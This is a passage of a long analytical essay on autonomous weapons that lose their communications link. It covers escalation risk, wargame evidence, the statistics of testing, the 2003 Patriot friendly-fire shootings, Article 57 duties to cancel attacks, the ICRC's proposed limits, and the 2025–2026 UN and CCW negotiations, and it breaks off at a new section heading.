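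Laird's example is a war in the Baltic region around 2030, in which NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO only wants to expel an invading army, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same radars and command posts. Russian leaders might therefore think that NATO was preparing to destroy their nuclear weapons, and feel pressed to use them first. A call between leaders could calm this fear much more easily if NATO could stop the swarm while they talked.

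Losing contact with a weapon is a different problem from speed, which is what most writers on escalation worry about. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre pointed to stock markets, where trading programs react in milliseconds and have contributed to sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too far, but armies have no agreed way to pause the fighting. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which machines on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Even a perfect communications link would not help if everything were over in a second. When a drone circles for nine hours without a link, people have plenty of time to decide to stop it but no way to do so.

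*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes the best-known experiment on the subject, a wargame exploring whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. It was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how autonomously their systems operated, and they used these settings to signal resolve.

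In the game described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. Her team had speculated that robots might destroy only one another without anyone much caring. Instead, people died in the game, and "it was a different game after that". The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

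The players used autonomy as a signal. Giving up control can make a threat more convincing, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window. A government might therefore choose certain weapons precisely because it can't call them back. If the other side doesn't give way, neither government can then prevent a clash.

The game is weak evidence of how likely any of this is, because a single game can show that something is conceivable but not how often it would happen. RAND describes the study as exploratory. The weapons were imaginary, so people had to decide how the machines would behave. RAND's listed findings also concern speed and autonomous settings, not jammed links.

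*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game in which 107 national-security experts faced a crisis between the United States and China, where a new American weapon on automatic fire causes Chinese casualties. The designers built in the accident, so the game cannot be used to estimate how often such weapons misfire. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games run as a randomised trial, which allows a fairer comparison than a single game. Varying the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is some evidence against the gloomier predictions, but the players were reacting to a rival's general use of AI, not to weapons that nobody could stop.

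Work published since 2025 has not settled this question. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation among the risks of AI weapons, but it argues for regulation and does not test this claim. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from 2023, uses a mathematical model of two major powers in a dispute over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. The model covers how a war starts, whereas recall matters more for stopping one. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis. According to its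 subtitle, the answer to the title's question is still unknown.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, calls a situation stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first, so that any war is deliberate. Fear of losing quickly at machine speed could undermine this stability, for instance by pushing governments to launch nuclear weapons on a warning alone. On the other hand, armies want weapons that work, and leaders dislike having their options limited when a conflict might escalate. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz writes mainly about nuclear forces and says that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not exist yet.

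Horowitz's reassurance applies only partly to weapons without a link. Leaders who want to keep their options open should avoid such weapons in a crisis, or at least keep the flights short. But he also expects people to trust a new technology too much before they have seen it fail. An army that trusts such a weapon too much might set its timer to six hours when one would have been prudent.

Supporters claim that autonomous weapons are not escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website. A government that loses a drone does have less reason to retaliate than one that loses a pilot. But this argument covers only the attacker's losses, not deaths among the people attacked, and RAND's game suggests that the first human deaths may change the conflict.

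Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid clashes at sea. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the deployment of autonomous systems. The forum would not stop a drone that was out of contact, but a government could use it to warn its rival that some drones were still in the air and say when their fuel would run out. The rival could check this by watching whether the attacks ended on time.

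### Nobody can recall a shell either

Nobody can recall an artillery shell or many kinds of missile after firing, so an objection to every weapon without recall would also apply to most of the world's artillery. This comparison is fair but limited, because weapons without recall differ in how long they fly, how much ground they may strike and whether a person chose the target. The figures below are approximate.

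| Weapon | Time beyond control | Where it may strike | Who chose the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | A minute or so | Close to the aim point | A person |
| Drone with terminal homing | 20 to 80 seconds after the link fails | The marked object | A person |
| Ballistic missile fired 1,000 km | 10 minutes | Close to the coordinates | A person |
| Shahed-type drone sent 1,000 km to fixed coordinates | Over 5 hours | Close to the coordinates | A person |
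| Drone searching for trucks | 1 hour | Anywhere in its search area | The machine |
| Harpy in autonomous mode | Up to 9 hours | Anywhere in its search area | The machine |

If targets lapse at a rate of 5% an hour, about one shell in a thousand would land on a target that had lapsed during its flight, compared with about a quarter of Shahed-type drones. An army that worries about truces should therefore worry about ordinary long-range drones too, even though people chose their targets. The loss of recall is mainly a problem of long flights, and critics go too far if they treat it as unique to weapons that choose their own targets.

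Letting a weapon choose its own targets enlarges the area it may strike. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and films a strip 500 metres wide covers 50 square kilometres in an hour. A shell that lands within 200 metres of its aim point can hit about 0.13 square kilometres, roughly 400 times less. An officer can check that smaller area just before firing, but nobody can check 50 square kilometres and be confident that it will look the same an hour later.

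Some armed forces have paid to keep control of weapons during long flights. Newer versions of the American Tomahawk, a cruise missile that takes over an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, have a two-way satellite link that lets commanders redirect the missile on its way. This suggests that the military sees a drawback in losing contact with a weapon for so long, although it surely also wanted to be able to switch to a better target.

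### A recall channel can also be attacked

American intercontinental missiles have no such link, so nobody can recall one after launch or order it to destroy itself. The usual explanation is that an enemy who obtained the self-destruct code could destroy the whole force in flight. Supporters of weapons without a link can similarly argue that if a signal can send a drone home, an enemy will try to send that signal.

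Digital signatures address much of this objection. Headquarters signs each order with a secret key, and the drone carries only a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one. Taking apart a captured drone therefore wouldn't help an enemy forge orders. If each order also includes a serial number that the drone accepts only once, the enemy can't record a recall order and replay it later. Spies could still steal the secret key, and a programming mistake could leave a security flaw. An army can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each group of drones its own key. The drone can also receive a recall order without transmitting, so the channel need not reveal its position.

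Signatures don't help against jamming, so designers have to decide what a drone should do when no signal arrives. They could let it attack only if it has received permission in, say, the past ten minutes. This would keep people in control, but the enemy could stop every attack with a jammer, and the army would lose the ability it bought the drone for. If the drone instead continues until it receives an order to stop, jamming only prevents a recall, which would be impossible anyway on a drone without a recall channel. The objection is therefore much stronger against permission that expires than against a signed order to stop.

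Receiving a recall order of this kind still requires an antenna and adds some weight and some risk of a software fault, which matters in a drone that sells for $500. The order would be of little use in the last 500 metres of a dive at a truck with a jammer beside it, but the dive lasts only about twenty seconds, and the decision to attack will hardly be out of date by then. Over a flight of several hours, the drone may well fly out of range of jammers several times, and an order that it misses at the first opportunity can still reach it at the next.

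## Can the behaviour of such a weapon be predicted and tested?

An army would seldom need to call a weapon back if it knew before launch what the weapon would do. Critics doubt that anyone can know this, while supporters expect testing to settle it. They disagree partly because people use the word "unpredictable" for three different problems.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

A drone that searches for trucks may fail at random, for instance when a sensor breaks or a rare bug steers it into a house. Engineers can't predict which flights will fail, but after enough flights they can estimate how many will.

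The drone may also meet conditions unlike those in its training pictures, such as snow-covered trucks when it was trained on summer pictures. Its record on summer roads is then a poor guide to how it will behave in snow.

Even if the drone works exactly as designed, its user doesn't know where, when or what it will strike, because that depends on which truck comes into view. The ICRC (2019) stressed this uncertainty in a working paper for the Geneva talks, calling the consequences of using autonomous weapons unpredictable because the user is unsure of the specific target, time and place. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A mine's trigger is simple and may work every time, but the person who lays the mine can't know whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it, and testing the trigger wouldn't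 change that.

The ICRC wants states to prohibit as unpredictable only those autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability, meaning that a system does what people expect, from understandability, meaning that it does so for reasons people can understand. A neural network might find trucks on familiar roads 99 times out of 100 without anyone being able to explain how. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced the study, noted that it was unclear how to measure or enforce a suitable level of either quality.

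Engineers need to understand how a system works to reason about cases they haven't tested. Scharre describes an experiment with neural networks that recognised ordinary objects about as well as people do. When shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A test with ordinary photographs would have missed these errors. Scharre nevertheless objects to calling every complex system unpredictable. Such a system may behave safely in most conditions, but nobody knows exactly where those conditions end.

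### Why a battlefield is not a test range

A test range has a limited number of vehicles, in good repair, on ground that the testers know. At the front, trucks are burnt, muddy or loaded with salvaged parts, and smoke drifts across the picture. Training data may not cover these conditions. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor, scarce or biased data can lead to unpredictable and harmful results. Some weapons use AI models first built for civilian purposes, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, so the original training pictures may contain few military vehicles.

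Testers can also overlook the effects of well-known conditions. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the fault, and the aircraft were nearly lost. Holland Michel (2021) concluded in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that developers cannot anticipate.

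Self-driving cars have better records than these weapons, because American companies must report crashes that happen while some form of autonomy is engaged. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) cites an analysis of these reports from San Francisco, where most of the cars operate, that found four general types of crash, one of which is missed detections. The cars cover the same city repeatedly, and their makers can study each crash. The makers of a drone that flies once over unfamiliar ground and then explodes have much less to learn from.

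An enemy changes conditions on purpose, by deception or by fighting where the weapon works badly, whereas nobody in San Francisco gains much by making the cars fail. Suppose a drone makes a wrong strike on 0.1% of flights in clear air and on 20% of flights through smoke. If 5% of flights meet smoke, the overall rate is about 1.1%. An enemy who notices the weakness and lights enough fires to put smoke in the way of half the flights raises the rate to about 10%, without any change to the drone. Testers who had flown it 300 times in clear air would have had a 74% chance of seeing no wrong strikes.

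### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose instead that the tests include a realistic mix of conditions, and that a drone completes 300 flights without a wrong strike. If its true rate of wrong strikes were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. It may be zero. But it may also be just under 1%, which would mean up to 10 wrong strikes in 1,000 launches. For n trials without a wrong strike, the highest rate that remains plausible is

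1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Trials, none with a wrong strike | Highest plausible rate | Wrong strikes in 1,000 launches at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 393 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A single wrong strike in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that each flight is an independent sample of the conditions the drone will meet in war. Three hundred passes over one parked truck on a sunny afternoon provide little more evidence about the recognition software than a single pass. If an army expects three kinds of light, four of weather and four of terrain, there are 48 combinations, and 300 flights provide about six for each. Even if none of those six produced a wrong strike, the true rate of wrong strikes for that combination could be as high as 39%. Testing every combination to the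 1% level would take about 14,400 flights.

An army that builds drones by the million could manage that, since a test drone without a warhead can fly again. But the 48 combinations leave out the season, the type of vehicle, the number of civilians and everything the enemy might do, and each addition multiplies the total. In a 2015 report that Scharre quotes, the US Air Force's chief scientist wrote that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all.

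### Testing software that changes every few weeks

A trial provides evidence about the version of the software that flew. If developers retrain the network on new pictures, the new version may handle the old conditions differently, so the 300 clean flights no longer set a reliable limit on the failure rate. If the software were updated every four weeks, repeating 300 flights for each version would take 75 flights a week, and repeating 3,000 would take more than 100 a day.

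Changes to the code can also introduce new bugs. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. An update with 2,000 new lines would contain 30 to 100 errors at the average rate and at most one at the best rates. Most bugs are harmless, but a developer in a hurry is unlikely to achieve the best rates.

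Developers can save time by replaying recorded video through a new version of the software to check that it still recognises what the old one did, a form of regression testing. This would show, for example, if the new version mistook a bus for a troop carrier. However, the recordings contain only past conditions, and developers often update the software because the enemy has created new ones.

There is little public evidence on how thoroughly armies retest drones after updates. The closest comparison is the Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that the user test of one Patriot software version began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013, after a second regression test. A drone with monthly updates would have gone through about eight versions in that time. A drone is much simpler than the Patriot and should need less testing,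 but probably still more than a few weeks. A commander may still reasonably prefer a hastily tested version to an old one that the enemy already knows how to fool, though the risks of both are uncertain.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is also the best-documented case of automation failing in conditions its users had not prepared for. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against missiles that home on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and succeeded against eight and probably the ninth. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

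The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Register (2004), citing the British defence ministry, reported that it was returning in the early hours of 23 March, while Scharre dates the shooting to 24 March. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. A separate system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves by radio should have exposed the mistake, but it failed. The Patriot needed human approval to fire, and its operator accepted the software's classification.

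The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April one of them falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The crew switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was still set to fire automatically and launched at once. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Scharre reports that Army investigators never established why it targeted that aircraft.

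The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, though, nine enemy missiles arrived amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, more than 4,000 for every missile. The panel also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded crews' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

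Better testing might not have prevented the shootings. The identification system had already performed badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Its failure was predictable, but it was much harder to foresee what would happen when that failure coincided with a misclassification and a trusting operator.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and an army would need roughly 61,000 trials without a mistake to rule out a rate that high. But the same two shootings made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, according to Scharre.

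The Army later changed the Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. DOT&E concluded in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board's main remedy was to give operators more control over the system's actions, which is impossible for a drone that has lost its link.

### When every copy fails together

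The Patriot shootings show that human control doesn't prevent every mistake, but Scharre argues that it limits how often a mistake is repeated. By his account, a Patriot locked onto an American F-16 the day after the Tornado was shot down, and the F-16's pilot fired on the Patriot and destroyed its radar. Scharre thinks that a Patriot nobody could stop could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, because the conditions that led to the first shooting would probably have recurred. Nobody can verify this, but to stand the system down, the Army needed people who knew what had happened and could reach the launchers.

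His larger concern is a fault that every copy of a program shares, whereas people tend to make different mistakes. If 200 operators each have an independent 1% chance of picking a wrong target, they make two mistakes on average, and the chance of more than ten is below one in 100,000. If instead 200 identical drones fly every day, and conditions fool their shared program on 1% of days, the average is still two wrong strikes a day, but all 200 drones strike wrongly on one day in 100 and none do on the other 99. A month of trials would have about a three in four chance of missing the fault.

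Real cases fall between these extremes. Drones in different places see different things, and operators with the same training or orders can share an error. Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to trust the software. Scharre's argument is strongest when many copies of the same weapon fly at once over similar ground.

Scharre compares two radar-homing weapons to show how much flight time matters. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or suspected radar. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours by his figure, well below the nine hours Allen gave. If the same fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have at least 30 times as long to find a friendly radar, over a much larger area. A crew could stop launching either weapon after seeing the first mistake, but any Harpies already in the air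 could be impossible to recall for hours.

An army can reduce this danger without a link by sending a few drones first and waiting to learn what they hit. It could also load different programs onto different drones, although programs trained on the same pictures may make the same mistakes. Both measures take time or money, and a small first wave warns the enemy.

### Limits and service records

Supporters can reply that an army only has to test a weapon in the conditions in which it will use it. If the drone flies only in daylight, in dry weather and over open farmland, the 48 combinations shrink to one, and all 300 flights count towards it. A small search area and a short time limit also make it easier to predict where and when the weapon will strike, and a narrow target profile, such as tanks or a particular radar signal, makes it easier to predict what it will strike. According to Grounded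 Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute recommended limits of this kind in a joint report in 2020, so critics and supporters partly agree on how to make such weapons more predictable.

The limits make the weapon less useful. A drone restricted to dry days can't be used during a rainy week, and one that can't fly at night misses trucks that move after dark. The limits also don't prevent random failures or stop an enemy from changing conditions inside the permitted area.

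Weapons that select targets by themselves have also been in service for decades, and armies have not treated them as unmanageable. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argued that common fears ignore how armed forces use weapons, as part of a larger process for applying force. It judged that the dangers people fear pose a low risk of civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces. That is a fair reply to the fear of a machine used without planning, but part of the process takes place after launch and is lost when the weapon has no communications link.

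Most of the service record also comes from weapons used in easier conditions. The ICRC notes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. A ship's gun that has shot at incoming missiles for 30 years under these conditions provides much less evidence about a drone searching a road between villages than about other ships' guns. Mines have a longer record than any of these weapons and operate unsupervised. The harm they did to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines.

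The Harpy is a closer match, since it searches for targets without a link. Its target profile is unusually narrow, because few civilian objects emit the same signals as an air defence radar. But its owners don't appear to have published how many they have launched in autonomous mode or what those weapons hit, so an error rate can't be calculated even for this weapon.

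## What do the law and the Red Cross require?

An army must decide whether it may lawfully launch a drone even if it can't say how often the drone will strike wrongly. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has no article on weapons that operate without a communications link. States apply its general rules instead, most of which they set down in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

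### Duties before and during an attack

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. It also forbids weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit. The rule of proportionality forbids excessive civilian harm even when the target is lawful.

Article 57 of the Protocol also requires planners to do everything feasible before an attack to verify that the target is lawful, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to spare civilians. Once the attack is under way, they must cancel or suspend it if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a commander may take jamming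 into account.

Russia and Ukraine have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. Customary law, the practice that states accept as binding, includes many of the same rules. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law words the duty to cancel an attack slightly more loosely than the Protocol does, requiring each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel it.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". If a drone recognises a red cross on a roof and breaks off its dive, it is carrying out a precaution that somebody built into it, and the person who launched it remains answerable for the attack.

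### Does the duty to cancel require a link?

Suppose a commander sends a drone at two o'clock to spend an hour searching a stretch of road for enemy trucks. At twenty past two, a reconnaissance unit reports that a column of refugees has turned onto the road. If the drone has a working link, the commander must call off the attack. Without one, nobody can call it off, even though the danger has become apparent.

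On a strict reading of Article 57, the commander was wrong to launch at all. The article requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their operations, and its duty to cancel means little if an army may choose weapons that make cancelling impossible. On the opposing reading, the article governs what commands do when they learn something, but does not oblige them to remain able to learn it or act on it. Supporters can point out that armies have fired shells and ballistic missiles for decades without any means of recall, and that few lawyers consider those weapons unlawful for that reason. They think a commander can meet the duty before launch, by checking the area and limiting the target profile, search area and time.

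Turkey came close to stating this second view in September 2026. Its delegate told the expert group that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting. Italy later described the group's agreed text as recognising control that people exercise directly or indirectly, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Limits set before launch could plausibly count as indirect control.

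Much depends on what counts as "the attack". If it is the whole hour of searching, the commander has a duty throughout that hour to cancel if circumstances change, but no way to do so. If each dive at a truck is a separate attack, no person has verified that truck or weighed the harm to whoever is next to it. This interpretation is worse for supporters of autonomy, because the duties before an attack would also go unperformed. They are better off treating the search as one attack and limiting its length and area so that little is likely to change.

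The comparison with shells supports these weapons only for short flights. At the 5% hourly rate used earlier, a commander's approval would go out of date during about one in 3,500 twenty-second dives, but about one in four six-hour searches. A commander who launches a six-hour search knowing that risk can hardly claim to be surprised if the approval goes out of date.

The duty to choose weapons carefully may matter more than the duty to cancel an attack. If a drone on a fibre-optic cable could reach the same road, the commander would need a good reason to send one that nobody could stop. If the cable was too short and the only other option was artillery, the searching drone might be the more careful choice. On this reading, which seems to fit the text best, a commander may use a weapon without a link but needs a reason, which must be stronger the longer the flight and the more civilians nearby.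 International courts do not appear to have ruled on the question.

### What the Red Cross asks for

The ICRC set out its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021 and has kept to it since. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it wants states to limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use, and to require human supervision.

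The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) defends a draft clause against using a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, arguing that it puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. For a drone under jamming, the user would have to know before launch how the software behaves in the smoke, weather and deception it is likely to meet, because nobody could correct it afterwards. The ICRC also asked states to keep a requirement to test weapons in realistic and variable environments.

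The ban on using autonomous weapons against people would go beyond existing law, which allows attacks on enemy soldiers. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such use would not carry a significant risk of violations. The software would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires when it detects a person could hardly follow that rule.

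The proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It would outlaw a drone that searches for and attacks infantry after losing its link, whatever its time limit. A drone that searches for and attacks tanks would remain lawful, even though its strikes kill crews. An operator could mark a soldier and let terminal homing finish the attack, because a person chose the target.

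The remaining weapons would be subject to a combination of limits, and jamming affects some of them much more than others.

| Limit | Reason | Effect of losing the link |
|---|---|---|
| Target: only objects that are military by nature | A tank stays a military objective, while a bus may stop being one | None, because the target profile is on board |
| Duration | The user's judgement has to apply to a particular attack, and it goes out of date | None, if the drone has a timer |
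| Area and scale | The user has to be able to assess what is there | The boundary holds only while the drone knows its position |
| Situation: places without civilians | Mistakes are less likely to hit civilians | Nobody can respond if civilians arrive |
| Supervision: a person can step in and deactivate the weapon in time | Circumstances change and systems fail | Supervision ends |

The limit on targets would probably change the war in Ukraine the most. An object can be a military objective by its nature, as a warship is, or because of its location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. A drone can't tell from the bus's shape which it is doing. Nor can it tell from shape alone whether soldiers are using an ordinary van or one of the unmarked cars that both sides have driven near Kherson. Under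 the ICRC's rule, a drone without a link could search for armoured vehicles and perhaps purpose-built army trucks, but not vans. An army whose enemy moved mostly in vans would lose many of its targets. The drone couldn't select refineries or bridges either, but that would make little difference, because people choose those targets anyway.

It is less clear whether the requirement for supervision would ban every autonomous weapon that loses its link. Read strictly, it would, because nobody can step in without a link. But the 2021 position called for a combination of limits, so one could argue that a very short search of a small area makes up for missing supervision. The ICRC's paper of August 2026 is also some evidence against the strict reading. In it, the ICRC asked states to add the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objectives by nature, but not a clause requiring a permanent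 link, and accepted the rest of the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What the experts' draft does with lost contact

The draft of 18 December 2025 does not mention jamming or loss of communications. Under its closest clause, states should make sure that people can switch these weapons off in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy or disable themselves. If "or" applies, a drone with no link complies as long as a timer disables it after an hour, whereas "and" would also require a way for the drone to receive a stop order.

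Another clause says states should limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The draft gives no figures, so a time limit of an hour or a day could satisfy it. A single-use drone can attack only once, so the limit on engagements would have no effect on it unless states applied the limit to a whole wave. Otherwise, an army could launch 200 drones that each complied. The draft says states "should" take these measures but "must" have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. Those investigations will be difficult if the drone has destroyed itself and sent nothing back.

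The group finished its report on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to the design and development of the weapons. It does say that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. The cuts matter for a weapon without a link because what its makers do before launch has to replace what an operator would do afterwards.

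Panama regretted that guidance on applying human control in practice was also missing. France listed other gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Reviews of modified systems would matter for a drone whose software changes every month, since a lawyer who approved the old version has not examined the new one.

The group's agreed definition depends on what a weapon can do. The chair told the United Nations meeting that neither the designers' purpose nor the system's main function matters. A drone that can search for targets after losing its link would therefore seem to fall under the definition, even if its owner normally keeps an operator in charge. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the system picks. Like the similar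 American distinction, this leaves open whether drones may pursue individual tanks once the formation has scattered.

### Is existing law enough?

The week after the experts finished, Russia told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that international law already applies fully to these weapons. It saw no convincing argument for more restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate said the weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm, and that human control matters but each state should decide what form it takes. Under this position, every army could decide for itself whether a timer counts as control over a jammed drone.

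The United States also opposes the proposed binding rules. According to the United Nations transcript, it wanted the experts to spend several years clarifying how existing rules apply and what measures would help states comply, with subgroups for particular legal or technical issues. It also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practice. Its main reason was that both the technology and state practice are changing quickly, and it had worried that a definition might cover too many systems or too few. India feared that rules could hold back legitimate research and stigmatise new technology, and said that states face different security situations. Turkey does not want the group's work to lead to a binding treaty, and rejected any reading of the text that would require sharing source code or training data.

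Campaigners sometimes underestimate the case for relying on existing law. That law already prohibits using a drone that can't tell trucks from buses on a road full of buses. The operators who chased civilians near Kherson were breaking undisputed rules, and a new treaty would not have stopped them. Rules written for today's software might also be unsuitable in ten years.

But this position is weakest on lost contact. Existing law doesn't specify whether a commander needs a link, how long a search may last, or whether an hour's flight is one attack. By wanting further elaboration, the United States acknowledges that the rules need explaining. States could explain them without a treaty, as the United States prefers, by agreeing on guidance and publishing it. If each state writes its own guidance instead, the result may be the multitude of national interpretations that Austria warned the preparatory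 meeting would undermine the law. Russia's claim about reduced harm, like the supporters' case in general, lacks a published field comparison that would confirm it.

The ICRC proposes banning the use of these weapons against people and limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. Both limits would require new rules, because existing law allows attacks on soldiers and on vans that carry them. States would have to decide that the risk of error is high enough to give up some lawful targets. They have made such choices before, for instance when many gave up anti-personnel mines.

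### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the experts meet. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55%.

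In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 of the UN's 193 members (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC later described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without committing itself to a ban, so the vote doesn't show how many governments accept the ICRC's particular limits.

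The CCW, which meets in Geneva, decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that they mainly objected to making the instrument binding.

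The compromise gives the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. News reports disagree about whether this amounts to negotiations. ABC Color wrote that the parties had agreed to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press wrote that they had failed to do so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the verb "elaborate" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

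The ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and called the result a missed opportunity. It said concerns had sharpened during 2026, as AI systems proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. Three days after the conference closed, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should take the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The Swiss ambassador who presided saw the outcome as a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

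The new mandate requires the experts to develop an instrument, whereas the old one required them to formulate elements of one. But the states that opposed a binding text in November can oppose it again in 2028, and the consensus rule still gives each of them a veto. Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority can open treaty talks, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and the United States, Russia and Israel could likewise stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere because separate forums would deepen the divisions.

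## What do US rules say a weapon must do when contact is lost?

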